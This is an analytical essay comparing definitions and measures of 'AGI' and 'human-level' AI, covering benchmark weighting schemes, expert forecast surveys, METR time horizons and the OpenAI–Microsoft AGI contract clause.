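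Fourati supports the 24% figure by pointing out that it is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's puzzles, where two settings of the model got about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its score of about 6% on a difficult reasoning test. This is weak evidence because a benchmark's creators decide how hard to make it, so there is no reason the correct measure of general intelligence should produce similar percentages.

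Fourati is right that excellent mathematics should not cancel out a complete lack of memory in an average. But his method replaces a choice of weights with a choice of range for *p*, and a different range would give a different number.

These choices make no difference at the top of the scale, because no domain can score above 100% and so each average reaches 100% only when all ten domains do. The researchers can therefore disagree about whether GPT-5 was halfway to AGI and still agree on what would count as reaching it, provided they accept the same ten domains.

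That standard is stricter than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything on the list. A blind professor would earn few if any of the points for visual processing, so she could hardly score above 90%, though nobody would say she lacked general intelligence.

### A profile in place of a total

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind do not calculate a total. They report a system's percentile on each of ten faculties separately, as a capability profile. Eight of the faculties are basic:

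- perception
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

This list differs from the CHC one. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the total, but DeepMind measures it separately because it depends partly on hardware. DeepMind also leaves out creativity because judgments of quality are so subjective, although it includes related abilities such as switching between ways of thinking. A DeepMind profile would therefore cover only part of the creative yardstick.

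The two groups also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a model's use of a search engine as a workaround that can mask poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give people the same ones. They acknowledge that if a system can look up a historical date, the test no longer measures its memory. A system with good search and poor recall could therefore do well in Burnell's framework and badly in Hendrycks's.

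A profile contains more information than a total, and readers can weight the scores to suit their purpose. But researchers still have to combine several results into a score for each faculty. Memory alone includes facts, past events, skills and remembering to do things later. DeepMind doesn't specify how to combine the results.

People will also want a single verdict from the profile. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties is likely to perform well in many real situations. Using this standard means judging a system by its lowest score, and most people would not meet it. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If each pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, one in 11 would be. A machine could therefore be below the median on at least one faculty and still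 have a better profile than most adults.

DeepMind's published examples are profiles of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many tests are also public, so models may have trained on the answers.

### A measure without people

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-wrote DeepMind's framework, turns their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent agent will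 notice and change its guess.

Legg and Hutter define the intelligence of an agent, π, as a weighted sum over all the environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, with a maximum of 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment that needs 5 bits has a weight of 1/32, and one that needs 15 bits has a weight of 1/32,768. Raising the expected reward by 0.01 in the first environment adds about ten times as much to the agent's score as raising it from 0 to 1 in the second.

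A person pressing buttons can also be an agent, so in principle people would have scores on this scale and "human-level" would be a range of scores. Nobody can calculate those scores, because there are infinitely many environments and, as with Chollet's formula, no general procedure can calculate the program lengths. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the original measure "only a theoretical definition" and looks for a version that researchers can use on real agents.

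The formula still involves a choice of weights, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter's shorter account, points out that switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed constant. But K is an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Legg and Hutter suggested a rule for choosing the reference computer, such as taking the one with the fewest internal states. This would be a sensible convention, but others would be possible.

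*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments no more complex than 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter deliberately give simple environments more weight, as a form of Occam's razor. An agent that excelled at simple games might therefore get a high score even if it were hopeless at running a hospital.

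Any ranking of intelligence has to give some problems more weight than others. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes Chollet on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. If every problem counted equally, a person would therefore score the same as a random guesser.

### Whether people are generally intelligent

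Some researchers object to using people as the standard for general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that LeCun thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect."

Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment by LeCun in which a surgeon cuts the fibres of a newborn's optic nerve and reconnects them in a random order. No information would be lost, but LeCun thinks the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The brain is built for neighbouring fibres to carry signals from neighbouring parts of the scene. A learner without this built-in assumption could cope with either arrangement.

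Yampolskiy adds tasks that machines can do and people apparently cannot learn, such as estimating someone's age and sex from a picture of their retina. He defines a general agent as one that can learn anything any other agent can, so people do not qualify.

This is a convincing argument that people can't learn everything. It does not undermine claims about human-level intelligence, because those claims only require a machine to match what people can do. LeCun has said that it makes sense to talk about rat-level or human-level intelligence, but not artificial general intelligence. He objects to the step from "as capable as people" to "able to learn anything". Yampolskiy's definition is also much stricter than ordinary usage, in which "general" means broad. A general hospital, for example, doesn't treat every known disease.

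Yampolskiy also suggests that by Legg and Hutter's definition, averaging over all possible problems, the AI of 2020 was already smarter than any person. This doesn't follow, because Legg and Hutter give simple problems more weight, and an average that weights all problems equally can't rank anyone, as the theorem he quotes implies. He also bases the claim on an imagined single agent that combines the abilities of many separate programs.

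*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes replacing AGI as a goal with a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps in human skills. The emphasis on learning is useful because it gives less credit for skills acquired in advance. But the definition still mostly uses people as the standard, and somebody has to decide which tasks are important, which is again the problem of choosing weights.

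Majumdar treats this problem as unavoidable. In his formal account, calling a system AGI is meaningless without specifying a set of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a scoring rule and a resource limit. The weights for systems A and B can serve as these probabilities. A's expected score is 60 if all three kinds of task are equally likely and 70 if half the tasks are games.

Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is "a sociological comparison" and cannot define AGI. He is right that it depends on facts about a particular population, but so does "taller than the average Dutch adult", which is still true or false of any particular person. Heights are easy to compare because height is a single number. For intelligence, even a complete survey of the population would leave open how to combine the different abilities.

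He also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. How much this matters depends on what "small" means. Replacing 1% of the tasks can change an average score out of 100 by at most one point, so only a system very close to the pass mark is at risk. But slightly altering every task can make the average collapse, as George said happened when his team changed the brightness of Breakout.

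### The exchange in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary published in Nature in February 2026 by two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist, argues that machines have already reached the human level. In their view, people set standards for machines that they would never apply to one another. Children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, but their strengths are very different, and no individual excels at everything. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that if individual people count as generally intelligent, current language models should too.

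Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The first is basic literacy and the ability to hold a conversation, as in the Turing test. The second includes winning gold medals in academic olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human makes. Chen and colleagues say that the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that the third can't be a requirement for general intelligence.

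They are right that general intelligence doesn't require excellence at everything, as the blind professor shows. A person can even lack one of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues consider most important. Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he still did well on intelligence tests. If he had general intelligence, a machine that scores zero for memory storage could have it too.

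But a fair comparison has to consider a machine's whole profile of abilities. For almost every ability, there is some intelligent person who lacks it. If that excused each gap separately, a machine could lack sight, hearing, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and still qualify, although no person with all those gaps would count as an example of human-level intelligence. GPT-5's profile in the table above, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, is very rare among people.

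The expert level also relies heavily on tasks with clear answers and short time limits. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research problems in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. When both had 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Those results predate the *Nature* article, and newer agents can work for much longer, so the time limit at which humans begin to outscore agents has probably changed. The results still show that a machine can be well above or well below expert level at the same kind of work, depending on how long the work lasts.

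Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*, and Marcus published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI, which they say originally required flexible and reliable performance in new situations. They argue that high benchmark scores are not enough, especially when companies train models on similar questions.

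The main argument is that the same behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people could do so with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they reasoned about people as we do. In a more recent study, language models and human judges often agreed about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts.

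This is a good reason to distrust a total based only on correct answers. The argument would be weaker if it ruled out all behaviour as evidence, because we also judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do. The hidden process matters when it leads to different behaviour elsewhere, as it did with the news sources, and researchers can test for that. GPT-6 Astra's later success at unfamiliar games is evidence against the view that models merely repeat familiar patterns, though it doesn't show that they hold back when they should.

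The reply's economic evidence is less persuasive. Marcus and his co-authors cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms have seen meaningful returns. But firms can be slow to use a capable technology, and a profitable technology need not be intelligent, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out about the iPhone.

Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which the reply cites in support of its stricter standard. But the paper's ten-domain test measures behaviour too. If correct answers can't establish general intelligence, neither can a score of 100%, unless the tasks are unfamiliar enough to rule out the shortcuts that he and his co-authors describe.

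Both sides could agree on a machine's strengths and weaknesses and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues think a generally intelligent system can fail in some areas, because people do too. Marcus and his co-authors think unreliability in new situations rules out general intelligence, however many other tests the machine passes. A higher average score would not settle the disagreement, which is about which weaknesses a generally intelligent system may have.

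## How the definition changes forecast dates

A disagreement about what "human-level" intelligence means, like the one in *Nature*, can shift the forecast date by decades. The clearest evidence comes from surveys that asked AI researchers two questions that should have had almost the same answer.

### Every task and every job

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round, a survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading venues. Some estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, except tasks like jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. Others estimated when "full automation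 of labour" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a probability of 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so by any given year full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI. But the respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 and did not give full automation an even chance until 69 years later. Grace and colleagues assigned most questions to random subsets of the respondents, so the people answering each question should have had similar views about AI on average. The gap must therefore come mainly from differences between the questions.

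Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ. One plausible cause is that people who got the labour question had already given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a late date for all jobs. People who got the HLMI question had no such prompt, and were instructed to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

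Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from a Hungarian business news site, gives the results of the fourth survey. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, with 1,580 respondents in the analysis. The gap has narrowed but is still very large:

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
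| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Asking about jobs instead of tasks changes the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 56 years. That is more than the date changed between 2016 and 2024, when it moved 19 years earlier as language models went from a research curiosity to a product with hundreds of millions of users.

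The form of the question affects the forecast even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability, and their answers implied an even chance by 2040, 17 years away. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, and their answers implied an even chance by 2057, 34 years away.

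Grace and colleagues also tried a less direct method. They asked people how much of the distance to human-level ability their own research area had covered since they started working in it. If an area covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years and continues at the same speed, the time left is

T × (1 − f) / f

Someone who has seen 30% of the distance covered in nine years would expect the rest to take another 21 years at the same rate. The median result was 19 years, close to the HLMI answer and far below the 93 years for full automation.

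A reader who sees only a headline can't tell which definition a forecast uses. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* gives the HLMI date, but a title with 2116 would have been just as faithful to the survey. The abbreviation "HLMI" is also ambiguous. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) uses it both for AI Impacts' definition and for its own "human-level machine intelligence", which requires machines to do only *almost* all economically relevant tasks.

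### Settling a forecast about StarCraft

A narrower question should be easier to settle. In 2016, AI Impacts also asked about 32 specific milestones. One was for an AI to beat the best human StarCraft II players at least half the time, given only a video of the screen. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. The median respondent gave the StarCraft milestone a 10% chance of being feasible within two years, 50% within five and 90% within ten.

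AlphaStar then beat two professionals in December 2018 and later outranked 99.8% of players on the European ladder. Whether that fulfilled a forecast depended on the wording. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had given a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional by the end of 2018. AlphaStar did so 12 days before the deadline, but DeepMind kept the result secret until 24 January, so anyone who checked on New Year's Day would have concluded that no system had done it. *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about beating a professional, resolved on the day of the announcement, about six months before the date that its 258 forecasters had expected.

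The AI Impacts milestone was much harder to judge. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, reviewed all 32 milestones and at first counted this one as met. A reader of the forum version of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, objected in the comments that AlphaStar had not beaten the champions. Levermore agreed that "the best human players" probably meant the very best, not professionals in general, and changed his verdict to not met.

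Another commenter thought either verdict was reasonable. AlphaStar received game data instead of video, but a lab could probably have trained a program to read the screen. AlphaStar also played under a speed limit that the milestone never mentioned, and a faster version might have beaten anyone. These guesses matter because the milestone required only that a lab *could* do it within a year. Levermore instead looked for public evidence that somebody had done it, which is a different question but easier to check.

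Levermore scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. In a note of 3 March, he reported that changing his verdicts on StarCraft and one other milestone raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The StarCraft change had no effect because he had taken the forecast as 50%, which scores (0.5)² = 0.25 under either verdict. The other milestone was that a machine could explain its own play in any game it plays well, and Levermore changed it to true after ChatGPT explained its Scrabble moves to him. The forecast there was 10%, so its score rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 milestones, that increase accounts for the whole difference.

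Levermore counted ten milestones as met, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The interval reflects uncertainty about how many milestones had already been met.

The Atari milestone was also hard to judge. AI Impacts had defined it as outperforming professional testers on "all Atari games", and in 2020 DeepMind announced that Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual benchmark. In *Atari early*, Katja Grace noted that there are hundreds of Atari games. But researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a longer list, so she thought a good lab could probably master the rest within a year, and she judged the milestone more likely than not to be feasible. Three years later Levermore marked it false. He may have wanted a public demonstration, while Grace was willing to infer feasibility from the 57 games.

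### What current forecasts are about

The best-known current forecasts of general AI describe quite different events. Two come from Metaculus, where anyone can take part and the site scores participants on their accuracy. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass four tests:

- a text-only Turing test
- at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
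- a score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college admission exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- exploring every room in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The question on the "first general AI system" has harder criteria. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, direct a robot to assemble a detailed model car from its instructions, average 90% on a broad academic exam with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

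These conditions are far easier to check than "as intelligent as people", but they can make the date depend on details that few people care about. For example, a developer that trains a model on much of the web may be unable to show that the training data included fewer than ten SAT exams. A system could also do most office work very well but fail to meet the harder question's conditions because it can't assemble a model car.

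The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of prediction). Its post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. A footnote in the same post instead sets the threshold at beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

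The panel members forecast whether and when most of the panel would *agree* that such a system exists, rather than directly forecasting when it would exist. This is a practical way to settle a question that no one has the authority to decide, but it is easy to misreport. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after readers found an error involving this kind of question.

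The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Because the 2050 date assumes agreement before 2100, it is earlier than the overall median date. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts' 75% point, under the same assumption, is 2065, which gives a 60% chance by then, so the chance passes 50% in the late 2050s.

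A smaller survey used a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 about systems that handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those they were trained for. More than a fifth said such systems already exist. Putting the forecasts together:

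| Respondents | Date of answers | What has to happen | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Cybernews, 103 researchers | October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | In 3 to 5 years (22.3% said it already exists) |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | "First general AI system": four harder tests, one with a robot | October 2032 |
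| AI Impacts, published AI researchers | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, published AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |

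### Disagreement about words and about progress

The later dates in the table do not all belong to stricter definitions. HLMI covers physical tasks as well as office work, allows no exceptions for the hardest 10% of tasks, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is more lenient on all three points, yet its date is later, even though its panel answered more than a year after the AI Impacts respondents and had seen much stronger models. The requirements that the system be on sale and that most of the panel agree may explain some of the difference, but they seem unlikely to add many years. The rest presumably comes from who answered and how the institute put the question.

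AI Impacts tested how much definitions affect forecasts by asking similar people about either tasks or jobs. To measure disagreement about progress, one can ask different groups the same precise question, as the Forecasting Research Institute did using a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. This nine-year range is a real disagreement about progress, but it is much smaller than the 56-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation.

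A precise question also exposes mistakes quickly, whereas it would take longer to learn that an estimate of 2050 was too late. The panel's experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

People can understand the same forecasting question differently. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Much of that gap probably comes from different expectations about AI progress, since the staff also report much larger time savings from AI in their own work. But the two groups may also have different ideas of what a Nobel-level discovery is. The Cybernews respondents who think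 AGI already exists and those who think it is years away can all try the same models today, so at least part of their disagreement must be about what counts as AGI.

### Two decades inside the human range

"Human level" covers a wide range of ability, so a machine that keeps improving takes time to cross it. Two forecasters who fully agree about progress can therefore give dates that differ by up to roughly that much time if they define "human level" differently.

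Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimated that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the game. He counted from StarCraft's release in 1998 to AlphaStar's win over MaNa in December 2018. He started at the release because programmers could apparently write a program that beat a beginner almost as soon as the game came out.

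The end date is open to question. Korzekwa labels the 2018 level "superhuman" in his table, but in the text he writes only that AlphaStar was at "a broadly high professional level" and not necessarily better than MaNa, who had ranked about 13th in his circuit that year. AlphaStar also won under the most generous conditions it was ever given, and Korzekwa acknowledges that the comparison would be less favourable if it could not give commands faster than a person. If the range ends only when a machine beats the very best players under the conditions of the 2016 milestone, then by Levermore's revised verdict machines had still not reached that point in 2023, after 25 years.

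The start date is uncertain too. It rests on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and the early programs played the original game, while AlphaStar played its sequel. The 21-year figure is therefore best read as "a couple of decades, perhaps more". Someone who predicted human-level StarCraft for 1998 and someone who predicted it for 2023 could have had the same expectations about the programs.

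### Human working time as a unit

METR avoids the phrase "human level" and instead measures models by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to the models. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, and the model itself might finish in five minutes or fail after a day.

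Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One can write such a curve as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1. The model then has a 50% chance on a 16-hour task, 80% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task. The 80% horizon is only a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a report that leaves out the percentage could be wrong by a factor of four.

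The measure still needs a reference population, because faster experts would produce shorter horizons, but the choice of experts has only a modest effect on forecast dates. If the experts had been twice as fast on every task, each model's horizon would be half as long and the growth rate would be the same. The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so halving them all would delay any forecast threshold by about seven months, or less if growth were faster. This makes the measure much more useful to forecasters than a definition that can move the date by half a century.

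METR soon had trouble finding tasks that were hard enough. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, the researchers need it to fail enough of the tasks. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, well within the range of the tasks. METR enlarged the collection in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*), but by May it could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Above that level, the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the model's performance.

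METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. These two figures are roughly consistent. Going from o3's 110 minutes to Astra's 40 hours takes about four and a half doublings, or 16 months at that rate, and Astra came out roughly 16 months after o3. However, METR used different tasks for the two models, so the comparison is inexact.

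Using longer tasks doesn't settle which tasks to include. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging an argument may take a person much less than a week, so a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty for a machine when success depends on judgement. A one-week horizon applies to the kind of task METR used to measure it, mainly work with a checkable result.

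Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that the benchmark also exaggerates what models can do in ordinary research work. He cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, in which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He is right that a company's real tasks are messier than a benchmark's. But staff choose which tasks to give a model, and they are likely to try harder ones as it improves. That would hold down the success rate even if the model were improving as fast as METR's chart suggests, so OpenAI's figures do not by themselves show that METR's trend is wrong.

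## Why critics and company heads call it a marketing term

Several heads of AI companies would like to drop the term "AGI", and some of them call it marketing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it a marketing term in a CNBC interview at Davos in January 2025, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic chief says AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"*. He preferred to talk about a "country of geniuses in a data center". In August 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". His criticism was milder than Amodei's. He objected that companies use several definitions of AGI, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is 'not a super useful term'* (2025).

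Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About 'AGI'?* collects similar remarks. Marc Benioff of Salesforce called AGI marketing "hypnosis" and said he was "extremely suspect" of anyone who hypes it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed companies' claims to have achieved AGI as "benchmark hacking". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called the term "outdated", which suggests that it was once adequate.

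Critics outside the companies object to how the term is used as well as to the word itself. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that its definitions mostly serve the financial interests of the organisations trying to build it, and that the term helps those organisations avoid accountability while they collect private and public money. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, objects to the use of AGI to override other concerns in policy debates, because questions about jobs or energy look petty next to a machine that will supposedly solve everything.

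Amodei and these critics agree that AGI is a marketing term, but they agree on very little else. He expected AI to surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027, while Hanna and Bender say that AGI doesn't refer to any particular imminent technology. Calling AGI a marketing term is therefore not, by itself, evidence of how capable machines are or soon will be.

### How much of the charge applies to "human-level"

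Nearly all of these remarks are about "AGI". CNBC's headline treated "human-level AI" as another name for the same thing, but an AI can be general without being at human level. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term "AGI", says in the same article that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

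The complaint about missing definitions applies to both terms. In his own prediction, Amodei specified the population ("almost all humans") but not the exact tasks ("almost everything") or the conditions. "Human-level" is easier to make precise, however, because a speaker can apply it to a single test. On OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that the model in effect reached human level on ARC-AGI-3. Although the quotation appears in sales material, anyone can look up and dispute the test, the baseline and the scoring rule.

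People who call AGI a "marketing term" may mean that it has no fixed test, that speakers change its meaning to suit what they are selling, or that it brings in money and keeps critics away. The evidence for these three charges varies widely in quality.

### Most economically valuable work

The easiest charge to prove is that AGI lacks a test. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is harder to measure than it sounds.

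Suppose an economy has 100 jobs, of which 60 pay $30,000 a year and 40 pay $100,000, and a machine outperforms people only in the 40 better-paid jobs. Those jobs make up 40% of the total but earn 69% of the wages ($4 million of $5.8 million), so the machine meets the charter definition if "most" means most of the value, but not if it means most jobs. If competition from the machine then cuts pay in those jobs to $20,000, their share of wages falls to 31%, and the same machine no longer qualifies under either reading. The charter definition also leaves out cost, whereas the one in AI Impacts' survey requires machines to be cheaper than human workers.

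Even careful journalists word OpenAI's definition inconsistently. Fortune (2025) gave it as performing "most economically-valuable cognitive tasks", which excludes manual work such as plumbing. In Fortune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) gave it as "all economically valuable work", so a machine would fail if people were still better at a single trade. OpenAI also has a looser version, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

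In an interview published in January 2025, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that OpenAI had drawn up five levels of progress partly to get away from the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI, PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports. He added that some people would call each of the five AGI. Later that year he told a conference that even the same person will often define the term differently, according to AI Magazine (2025).

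### The clause in the Microsoft agreement

Between 2019 and 2026 a great deal of money depended on what AGI meant. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows a provision under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The terms changed several times:

| Date | How the parties would establish AGI | What depended on it |
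|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | No public procedure, only the charter definition | OpenAI planned to license "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as preferred partner |
| 2023 agreement, reported in December 2024 | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods |
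| April 2026 | None | Nothing |

The Information reported the $100 billion figure, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. It was the maximum total profit to which the earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. The condition was that OpenAI's systems were able to generate that sum, so OpenAI would not have needed to earn it first.

This definition of AGI is a poor measure of intelligence, since a dull program that sold well enough would qualify and a brilliant one that OpenAI gave away might not. But a contract needs a condition that a court can check, and this one was obviously meant to stop OpenAI from cutting off its investors before it could pay them. It is good evidence that people change the meaning of AGI to suit a deal. "Marketing" is an odd name for that, though, because the definition was in private documents and would have been embarrassing to advertise.

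The clause also gave both companies a reason to care about who decided whether AGI had been reached. Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could declare it, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) cites a Wired report that people inside OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI later. If that is accurate, a clearer test would have been a commercial problem for OpenAI. Nadella's scepticism also fitted Microsoft's commercial interests. He said he did not expect AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract" any time soon, and Microsoft kept its rights for as long as he was correct.

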